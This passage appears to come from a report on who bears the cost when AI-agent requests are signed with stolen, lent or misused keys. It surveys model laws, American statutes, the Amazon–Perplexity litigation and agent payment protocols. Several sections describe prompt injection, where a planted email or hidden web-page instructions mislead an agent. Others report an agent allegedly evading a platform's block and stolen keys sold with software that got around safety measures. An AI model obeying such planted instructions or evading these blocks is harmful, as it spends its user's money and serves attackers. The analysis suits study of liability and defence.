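- **Access through a relationship.** The sender's relationship with C, or with C's agent, gave the sender access to the method that C uses to identify its messages. An employee who knows where C keeps its private key would be an example.

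P's signature check falls under the first ground if P's terms describe it and C accepted them. P cannot rely on this ground if its server skipped part of the check, such as the timestamp.

Neither ground applies once C has told P that a message is not its own and P has had a reasonable time to act. Suppose a thief makes 600 requests before C notices and tells P, then another 50 during the hour P needs to block the key. If C had agreed to the procedure, P can treat all 650 requests as C's. If P's servers still accept the key the next day, P bears the cost of any requests the thief makes then.

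The second ground also fails if P knew, or would have known with reasonable care, that C had not sent the message. The article does not attach this condition to the first ground, so read literally, it lets P rely on a correctly checked signature even if the requests looked suspicious. A court might not go that far, since courts must also consider good faith under the model law.

P may find the second ground hard to use. The signature looks the same whether the sender was C's employee or a stranger, so P must identify the sender before it can show that they had a relationship with C.

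UNCITRAL lists 171 jurisdictions in 88 countries with legislation based on or influenced by the 1996 model law, but not all of them adopted Article 13 in full. India's Information Technology Act includes the easy cases but neither of the two further grounds. Under Australia's federal Electronic Transactions Act, a message binds its apparent sender only if that person sent or authorised it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A provider with customers in several countries would therefore do better to put the procedure in its contracts than to rely on the model law.

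### The American rule

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts laws for American states to adopt, took a different approach in its *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has enacted it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was "the act of the person". A party can prove this in any manner, for example by showing how effective a security procedure was at identifying the sender. California's *Civil Code section 1633.9* has the same wording.

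P's signature check is therefore evidence, which C can answer with its own evidence. According to the official comments on section 9, the strength of a security procedure affects how much weight the evidence deserves. A signature from a key locked in secure hardware would be good evidence that the request came from C's device. An ordinary API key would be much weaker evidence, because anyone who had seen it could have used it. C might produce logs showing malware on its laptop. If the court believes that a stranger sent the requests, they were not C's act, even though P checked every signature correctly.

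If the requests were C's act, their effect under section 9 depends on the circumstances, including any agreement between the parties. The Act also lets parties vary most of its rules by agreement, so P can still ask C to sign a contract that puts the risk of theft on C.

### Contracts that software makes

Under Section 14 of the Act, which covers automated transactions, two programs can form a contract for the people who use them, even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent". The comments describe it as a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. In 1999, the Act's drafters foresaw that AI might let programs learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left the courts to adapt the definition.

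UNCITRAL returned to the subject in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted in 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, the parties to a contract should attribute an automated system's actions by whatever procedure they have agreed. If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. An unexpected result does not by itself change the attribution.

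According to the guide, a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the action. The court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, and who benefited. That person need not have known about each operation.

The 2024 law fits today's AI agents better than the 1996 one, which was written on the assumption that a party had programmed or operated its own system, or had somebody do so on its behalf. C's agent may run on a model that another company trained and operates and that C has little control over, an arrangement the 2024 law was written to allow for.

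But "attribution" means something narrower in the 2024 law. According to UNCITRAL, Article 7 links a system's output to a person rather than to the system, and does not cover verifying who sent a message. Article 7 prevents C from arguing that the agent alone is responsible. If C says a thief used the key, P and C need another rule to resolve the dispute.

The UN General Assembly recommended the 2024 law to all countries that December, but it has no force in a country until the legislature enacts it. Until then, companies can write similar rules into their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting terms companies could use in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), though the European Law Institute had not approved the May version.

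### A stolen key, a lent key and a misled agent

P could receive valid signatures from C's key in all three of these situations:

| What happened | 1996 model law | Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | 2024 model law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger copied the key from C's laptop | C's message if P properly applied an agreed procedure, until C gives notice | not C's act, if C's evidence persuades the court | does not settle who used the key |
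| C lent the key to a friend, who used it more than C allowed | C's message, until C gives notice or P should have noticed | depends on what authority the friend had | does not settle who used the key |
| An email misled C's agent | C's message | C's act | C's action, probably |

In the second case, suppose C lends a friend the key for ten requests and the friend makes 5,000. The friend got the key through a relationship with C, so under the 1996 law P can treat all 5,000 as C's unless it should have noticed that they weren't. C might argue that P should have noticed, because C's account normally sends 50 requests a day and these came from another country. That argument may not help C if P relies on an agreed procedure instead of the relationship.

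In an American court, C could say that it did not make or authorise the other 4,990 requests. P might reply that C gave the friend the means to appear authorised. The court would decide between them by applying the law of agency, which governs when one person's acts bind another. The token cannot settle the dispute, because it does not record what C told the friend.

In the third case, both older laws treat the requests as C's because C's own software signed them. The 2024 law is slightly less clear. The email's author controlled what the agent did and may have benefited from it, and the guide treats both control and benefit as relevant. The requests are still more likely to be attributed to C, because C deployed the agent and gave it the key.

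Article 8, an optional provision of the 2024 law, could help C against some recipients. Under it, a recipient cannot rely on an automated action if C could not reasonably have expected the action and the recipient knew, or should have known, that C did not expect it. A seller that hid instructions on its own web page to make agents buy its products would meet the second condition. P knew nothing about the email, so it would not meet that condition and could still charge C for the requests. C may also have trouble with the first condition, since prompt injection is a well-known risk.

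### Attribution, authority and fault

A request can count as C's in law even if C did not authorize it and did nothing wrong. P's server checks whether the token authorized the request, but a court may also ask whether C had authorized the sender to use the token. For example, the friend's 5,000 requests may all have been within the token's limits, even though C had agreed to only ten.

Fault means failing to take reasonable care or breaking a duty. If C publishes its private key in public code by mistake, a thief's requests are still not C's act under section 9. But P might sue C for carelessness, or for breaking a promise to keep the key secret. P would then claim for the loss that C's mistake caused, which may be less than the list price of the requests.

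Conversely, C may owe P for a misled agent's requests even if C limited the agent's access and followed the usual security advice, so that only the email's author was at fault. C could try to recover the money from that author, or from the company that supplied the agent. UNCITRAL treats attribution as ordinarily a first step towards liability, which depends on other law.

These rules also apply only to certain relationships. Article 13 governs matters between the sender and the recipient. If somebody used C's key to get help attacking a hospital, the hospital could not use Article 13 to make C pay for the damage. P also should not treat a legal attribution as evidence of who carried out the attack, because Article 13 can let P rely on a message even after somebody has proved that an unauthorised person sent it. D could be in a similar position to C if D had agreed to P's token checks and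 S then spliced D's agent into a false delegation history.

In a longer chain, each party would bill the next for the thief's requests, possibly under different terms and different countries' laws. S might have to pay R for requests that S could not attribute to C. The next section covers card and bank payments, which have their own rules for unauthorised use.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

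American courts have begun to consider who is acting when an AI agent uses a customer's account. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for a customer. Amazon told Perplexity that agents in its store had to act transparently and that this one was not allowed there. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that avoided it.

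Amazon sued Perplexity that November. It accused the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization.

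Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under that decision, a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users voluntarily shared their credentials with it. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts, but the appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect.

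At the hearing in June, one of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a report on Stockopedia. On 4 August the court decided otherwise, largely because of how the software works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the steps:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
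2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for using the page.
4. The Assistant follows them in the customer's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says the court was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose customers to criminal liability. A claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason. The court lifted the order, and on 10 September it rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

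A customer's permission was therefore enough, at this early stage of the case, to defeat the hacking claims against Perplexity. It may not be enough for an agent that runs on its maker's servers and logs in to Amazon from there, because that is closer to *Power Ventures*, which the court distinguished but did not overrule. Wilson Sonsini advises agent makers to avoid connecting their own computers directly to the websites their agents use.

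The court also left other kinds of claims open, including tort claims. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's statement that little or no case law directly addresses responsibility for AI agents. In comments on the same page, law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote stating that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. He asks what this means for customers, whom Amazon might now be able to sue.

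The August decision did not settle whether an agent has to identify itself. Amazon now relies more on contract law. In September it blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and showed Muse's users a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. On the same day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns the path the data took, it could undermine the August decision.

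Giving the agent its own key and a token from the customer could solve the practical part of this dispute. Amazon would see that an agent was shopping and which customer had authorised it, and the agent would not need the customer's password. But Perplexity might not want this, because Amazon could then refuse the agent more easily.

### Stolen AI keys and relays in court

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of stealing API keys from customers of its Azure OpenAI service and using them to sell access with custom software that got around the service's safety measures. The court issued a temporary order that let Microsoft seize a website the group used. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The court's order was directed at the accused thieves, so it did not decide whether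 the customers had to pay for any use they made of the keys.

P might bring a similar claim against a relay that uses stolen keys. If a relay opened its own accounts, P could rely on contract law, or it could close the accounts and, if it could find the operator, tell them to stop. An operator who then carried on would have trouble using Perplexity's defence, because a relay's own servers send the requests to P.

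## Signed payment mandates and the allocation of loss

Banks and card companies have long had rules about who pays when somebody uses an account without permission. Many of these rules depend on how the parties checked the payment, so a bank can often apply them without identifying the thief. A model provider that can't trace a request could divide the loss in a similar way. Google and Mastercard have published formats for signed records of what a customer has allowed an AI agent to buy.

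### Business bank transfers

The Uniform Commercial Code is a set of model commercial laws that American states enact with small variations. Its Article 4A covers wire transfers and similar payments, mostly between businesses. Suppose C's bank receives an order in C's name to send $40,000 abroad, and C never authorised it. Normally the bank would bear the loss. Section 4A-202 makes an exception, which the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2026) gives in its current New York form. The bank can treat the order as C's, "whether or not authorized", if three conditions hold:

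- C and the bank had agreed on a security procedure for checking orders.
- The procedure was commercially reasonable.
- The bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed the procedure, along with any recorded instruction from C about which orders to accept.

To decide whether a procedure was reasonable, a court looks at what C asked for, the usual size, type and frequency of C's payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The law deems a weaker procedure reasonable if C chose it after refusing a reasonable one and agreed in a record to be bound by unauthorised orders. C therefore can't turn down confirmation calls on those terms and later object that the bank didn't call.

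C can still escape the loss under section 4A-203 (New York State Senate, *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*). C must prove that the order did not come from anyone it had entrusted with payments or the security procedure, and that the thief did not get in through C's systems or use information from a source C controlled.

The outcome doesn't depend on whether C was careless. If the thief copied the login details from C's well-protected laptop, C bears the $40,000 loss. If C can prove that the details leaked from the bank's computers, the bank bears the loss. If nobody can find out how the thief got them, C pays, because C has the burden of proof. New Hampshire General Court's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, the state's version of the rule, amended in 2022, sets the same burden.

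This is harsher on C than the American rule for ordinary electronic messages, under which C would only have to persuade a court that someone else sent the order. Article 4A can allocate the loss without identifying the thief, but the parties still have to establish where the breach happened.

### Consumers and cards

Consumers have more protection under Regulation E, a federal rule that covers electronic transfers from their accounts, including debit card payments. Someone who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. The limit is usually $500 for a later report, though a person who does not report thefts shown on a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

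A payment does not count as unauthorised if the account holder gave the card to the person who made it. Suppose a woman lends a friend her debit card for $50 of groceries and he spends $800. The bank does not have to refund the other $750 unless she had already told it that he could no longer use the card. A card taken by robbery or fraud does not count as given.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* points out that Regulation E was not written for AI agents making payments. A court might treat a shopping agent as the customer's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under the anti-hacking law, which would make the agent's purchases her own. Or it might treat the company that runs the agent like a friend she gave her card to. In either case, she would probably have trouble getting a refund if the agent bought the wrong thing. The outcome is less clear if an attacker takes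 over the agent with a planted email, since she never gave the attacker access to anything.

The card networks also allocate losses by contract. Until October 2015, the bank that had issued an American card usually paid when criminals copied the card's magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop. The networks then changed their rules so that the shop's bank paid if the original card had a chip and the shop's terminal could not read chips. The shop's bank normally passed the cost on to the shop. Petrol stations had until April 2021 to convert their pumps.

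If a criminal buys something with a copied card, the terminal's records show whether the shop could have read a chip, which is enough to decide whether the shop or the card's issuer pays. This liability shift gave shops a reason to buy new terminals. Card networks could enforce it because they had contracts with the banks on both sides, and most shops could not afford to stop taking cards. P has no such contracts covering a relay's hidden customers, and those customers do not depend on P the way shops depend on cards.

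### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The version now on the project's website is 0.2. Google has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, and two of the alliance's working groups are continuing the work.

In AP2, a mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay for. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has not yet found. A closed mandate approves one particular purchase. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy certain shoes if the price drops below $100. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

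1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable shoes and shops, and the payment mandate lists the acceptable amount, payees and cards. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the limits to the shopper. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, without a language model. If the shopper approves, for example with a fingerprint, it has the mandates signed.
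3. The agent finds the shoes for $95. The shop signs a description of the order.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed order.
5. The company that holds the shopper's card details checks the payment mandates and releases a payment credential. The shop checks the checkout mandates.
6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

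If the shopper is present at the end, the agent can skip the open mandates and show the finished order on the trusted surface for approval.

| Document | Who signs it | What it ties together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop's order | the shop | items and price |
| Open mandates | the shopper's key, or the agent provider's | the limits and the agent's key |
| Closed mandates, shopper absent | the agent's key | one order, its amount, payee and card, and the open mandates |
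| Closed mandates, shopper present | the shopper's key, or the agent provider's | one order, its amount, payee and card |
| Receipts | the shop and the payment processor | the result and the closed mandate |

In a dispute, an investigator would check the signatures, recompute the hash of the order, and confirm that the order, mandates and receipts all match. If they do, the shop cannot plausibly deny the price it offered, and the investigator can tell whether the purchase stayed within the limits. A $95 purchase from an approved shop would be within them, but a $140 purchase would not, and the company that holds the card details should have refused to release a payment credential for it.

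The mandates are weaker evidence of what the shopper approved. AP2 allows the shopper's approval to be signed in two ways. In the first, an issuer outside the agent's company, such as a bank, gives the shopper a credential, and the mandate is signed with the shopper's key. That signature can't prove that the shopper read the screen. In the second, the company that provides the agent obtains the shopper's consent and then signs with its own key. If the shopper later denies having consented, this signature shows only that the company's key was used, and the company may be the party the shopper is complaining about.

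AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is currently infeasible, and treats every agent as a possible attacker. A mandate's limits are meant to cap the damage. A mandate can set a total budget of $1,000 for repeated purchases, but whoever checks the budget must add up the earlier payments, as with quotas on model access. For a single purchase, the agent must not submit a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first. A dishonest agent could ignore this rule, so card companies and payment processors may also refuse overlapping orders.

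The current version leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it could record what S allowed its own agent to buy, but not a chain from R through S to C's agent.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) was a draft, version 0.1, as of April. The record has up to three layers:

| Layer | Signed by | Contents | Lifetime |
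| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | the company that issues the payment credential | the user's email address, the card's last four digits and the user's device key | about a year |
| 2, user confirms the purchase | the user's device key | the final order and payment | about 15 minutes |
| 2, agent acts alone | the user's device key | the limits and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, agent acts alone | the agent's key | the final payment for the network, and the final order for the shop | about 5 minutes |

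Here the user's device always signs, so the record provides more evidence about the user than it does under AP2's arrangement with an agent provider's key. The FIDO Alliance describes a biometric step before the agent can buy anything, which would connect the signature to a person at the device but would not show what happened to the agent's key afterwards. A thief who copied that key on the second day of a 30-day authorisation could sign purchases within the limits for another four weeks, unless somebody cancelled the authorisation.

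The two halves of the third layer contain the same identifier, so the network and the shop can later confirm that they saw parts of the same purchase. This does not require the network to learn what the user bought, or the shop to learn which other shops the user had approved.

Software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the shop, but the draft treats a product's brand, colour and size as background information. Mastercard gives the example of a request for a racket and some balls under $300 from one named shop. If the agent buys a child's racket for an adult, the user will want a refund, but the mandate may show that the purchase was within its limits.

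### Whether the signed record decides who pays

Neither AP2 0.2 nor Verifiable Intent decides who pays, and both leave the details of dispute resolution out of scope. The first version of AP2 included a table meant to outline how liability could be allocated in six situations, but it lists only the evidence for each. If the agent chose blue shoes instead of red and the shopper approved the order, the evidence is the signed order for the blue shoes. If somebody took over the shopper's account, the mandates don't help much and an investigator has to examine the login records. According to the accompanying text, every payment network will define its own liability contracts.

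It is not clear that any payment network has set a rule for who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard released products for managing the risk of AI agents and were working with Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. Those tools could supply evidence for a liability rule, but they do not themselves assign liability. In November, bankers at an industry conference were still discussing who should pay in such cases. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

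There may also be too little use of AP2 so far to base a rule on. Lumar, which sells website analysis software, found no verified production use of it by an outside company as of July 2026.

Two Internet-Drafts from September differ on what a signed record can settle. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) argues that agents can already prove who they are and record what they did, but that no specification states who owes whom when the work is wrong. It would require every contract between agents to include a liability term signed by both parties. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) objects to treating a valid proof as if it showed that a contract had been fulfilled, since a proof can show which actions an agent took without showing that they satisfied the person who asked for them. Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, works on agent transactions and has an interest in the answer, but the example of the child's racket illustrates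 the same problem.

The two views are compatible, because parties can agree in advance who will pay for a kind of loss and still need other evidence to decide whether such a loss occurred.

### An illustrative rule for model access

The following rule is an illustration, not a published proposal. It draws on Article 4A and the chip liability shift. A "loss" here means an unpaid charge or a cost that P incurs because of a request.

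1. R has a contract with P, so R starts as the recorded holder and pays for losses from its token.
2. A holder can declare a delegation. It signs a record with the new holder's name and key, the limits of the new token, and the most that the new holder can owe.
3. The new holder accepts by signing the same record, which includes a promise to pay P. From then on it is responsible for requests under its token.
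4. If a holder shares access without declaring it, or the recipient has not accepted, the last recorded holder stays responsible.
5. A holder who reports misuse owes nothing for requests that P accepts more than an hour later.
6. P bears the loss if it skipped a required check. If the holder proves that the key leaked from another party's systems, that party pays.

The promise in the third step matters because P otherwise has no contract with S or C. Existing formats contain some of what the record needs. In AIP, for example, the first block sets a spending limit and each later block names both parties, as Prakash describes. However, the recipient does not have to sign to accept.

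Suppose R has declared S, S has declared C, and both have accepted. S can owe at most $20,000 and C at most $1,000. P charges 50 cents a request, so S's 20,000 requests are worth $10,000 and the 1,000 requests for C's agent are worth $500.

A thief copies the token and key from C's laptop and makes 700 requests before C notices and tells P. The thief makes another 100 within the hour, and 100 more later because one of P's servers missed the update. C owes $400 for the first 800 requests, and P absorbs the $50 for the last 100. If S had let C use S's own broad token instead of deriving a narrow one, the thief could have run up charges of up to $10,000. S would have owed that money because it never declared anyone else as a holder of that token.

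**Undeclared resale.** S secretly sells 6,000 requests to a customer, X, for $3,600. They cost S $3,000, so S expects to make $600. X uses them for fraud, and P spends $5,000 on investigating and cleaning up. S is responsible for X's use, as in Horton's treatment of hidden sharing. It owes P $8,000, made up of $3,000 for the requests and $5,000 for the fraud, and so loses $4,400. P is compensated if S can pay, but it still doesn't know who X is.

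The rule may not persuade S to declare its customers. Suppose S makes $600 on each hidden customer, and one in 20 causes a $5,000 cost. The expected cost is $250 per customer, so if these customers would not buy openly, S makes more money by continuing to hide them. Hiding them would become unprofitable only if the cost exceeded $12,000. P could add a penalty for undeclared resale, but it would have to detect the resale to enforce it.

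A planted email misleads C's agent into making 900 requests for work that C never wanted, all within the token's limits. C owes $450 because the agent was C's and C had accepted responsibility for the token. This is hard on C, but C knew in advance the maximum it could owe and could have asked S for a smaller token.

### Recipients who cannot pay

Because the rule moves responsibility to anyone who accepts it, even if they can't pay, a dishonest reseller could use it to escape liability. R could set up S as a company with $500 in the bank, declare it, and have it accept responsibility for up to $20,000. If S then caused the $8,000 loss and closed down, P would recover $500 and R would owe nothing.

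Sharma's draft deals with this by having the parties put down money in advance. In its worked example, a buyer locks up the price of a job, 180 units of a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the seller posts a bond of 18. By default, the buyer's money goes to the seller only after a verifier has passed the work. The seller gets its bond back only after the challenge period has ended and all of its subcontracts are final.

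That works best for a job with a fixed price. If a fault is found after the buyer's money has been paid out, a bond of 18 covers only a tenth of the price. P's losses from misuse also have no natural limit. Sharma caps what the protocol itself can take from a seller and leaves larger losses to other remedies.

P could combine a deposit with a guarantee. Suppose S deposits $1,000 when it accepts the delegation and R promises to cover whatever S can't pay. If S closes down after the $8,000 loss, P takes the $1,000 and R pays $7,000. R would have a good reason to check its customers. It would also gain less from declaring them, because it would stay partly responsible, but it would still save the $1,000, and more if S were solvent.

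### Records from an interested party

R might also try to create a declaration after the loss. R could not forge S's signature, but S might agree to sign a backdated record if S had no money left. To prevent this, P could require a copy of the declaration before the token's first use and reject any that arrived later.

P has a financial interest in what the records show, since a missing record could save it money. In AP2, several parties hold the evidence. The shop and the agent may have the checkout records, and the agent, the card company, the network and the payment processor may have the payment records. If one party deletes its copy, an investigator can ask another, and the signatures would reveal any change. But AP2 does not specify how long anyone has to keep the records, so all the copies could be gone by the time a dispute starts.

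Article 4A handles a related problem by placing the burden of proof on the bank, which loses if it can't produce convincing evidence that it followed the security procedure. Under the illustrative rule, P could likewise have to produce the accepted delegation, the signed request and a log of its checks before it could charge anyone. Missing records would then be less of a risk to a holder.

### Small resellers and privacy

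Deposits cost small companies more than large ones. Suppose P demands a deposit equal to a month's maximum use, which is $10,000 for S, and S earns a 5% profit on its sales, or $500 a month. If S borrows the deposit at 12% a year, the interest is $100 a month, a fifth of its profit. A large competitor that borrows at 5% pays about $42 a month on the same deposit. S also has to keep signed records and respond to disputes, which take roughly the same work for a small account as for a large one.

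P could reduce the deposit for resellers with a good history or a small quota. Article 4A's test of commercial reasonableness allows for this kind of adjustment, since a court considers the customer's circumstances and the usual size of its payments. But new resellers have no history to assess, and fraudulent resellers are often new.

Named delegations would also give P a list of R's customers and their contractors. R may fear that P will approach those customers directly, and some customers have good reasons to want privacy. AP2 uses selective disclosure to limit a similar problem. If a shopper has approved ten shops, the mandate can contain a hash for each instead of its name, and the agent reveals only the name of the shop it uses. Random data in each hash keeps that shop from guessing the others, and the shopper's software can add decoy hashes to hide how many shops were approved.

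P could similarly receive a hash of each holder's name, while an independent company kept the names and the deposits. The company would confirm that a holder had a deposit, and reveal the name only if the holder failed to pay or P had evidence of serious misuse. However, P could not check the names against its list of banned customers. For rented chips, the data centre would still need to know who owned each customer, so hidden names would satisfy the export rule only if the independent company also checked ownership reliably.

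### The provider's own duties

P could abuse a rule like this by issuing broad tokens by default, ignoring signs of theft, and billing each holder for whatever a valid signature covered, including losses caused by P's own carelessness.

Article 4A limits this for banks. Most of the rights and duties in the two sections apply regardless of the contract's terms. A bank can agree to take more of the loss, but it can't use its standard terms to charge a customer for an unauthorised order after skipping the security procedure. A similar limit would stop P from using its contracts to exclude the sixth step of the illustrative rule.

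A test of reasonableness would also become stricter as technology improved. If most providers offered tokens tied to a private key and P still sold plain API keys, a court could decide that P's procedure was no longer reasonable. P would then bear losses from stolen keys, much as shops with old terminals bore the losses from copied cards. The test could also cover monitoring, so P might bear part of C's loss if P ignored an obvious jump in traffic from C's account.

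The case of the misled agent is harder, because the agent may run on one of P's own models. C chose what the agent could do, but only P can train the model to better resist planted instructions. AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent these attacks yet, so one successful attack would not show that P was careless. If P knew about a specific weakness and left it in place for months, there would be a good argument for making P share the $450 loss.

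No agreement between P and the holders could bind outsiders, so the $20,000 cap on what S owes P could not limit what the victims of X's fraud might claim from S, X or P.
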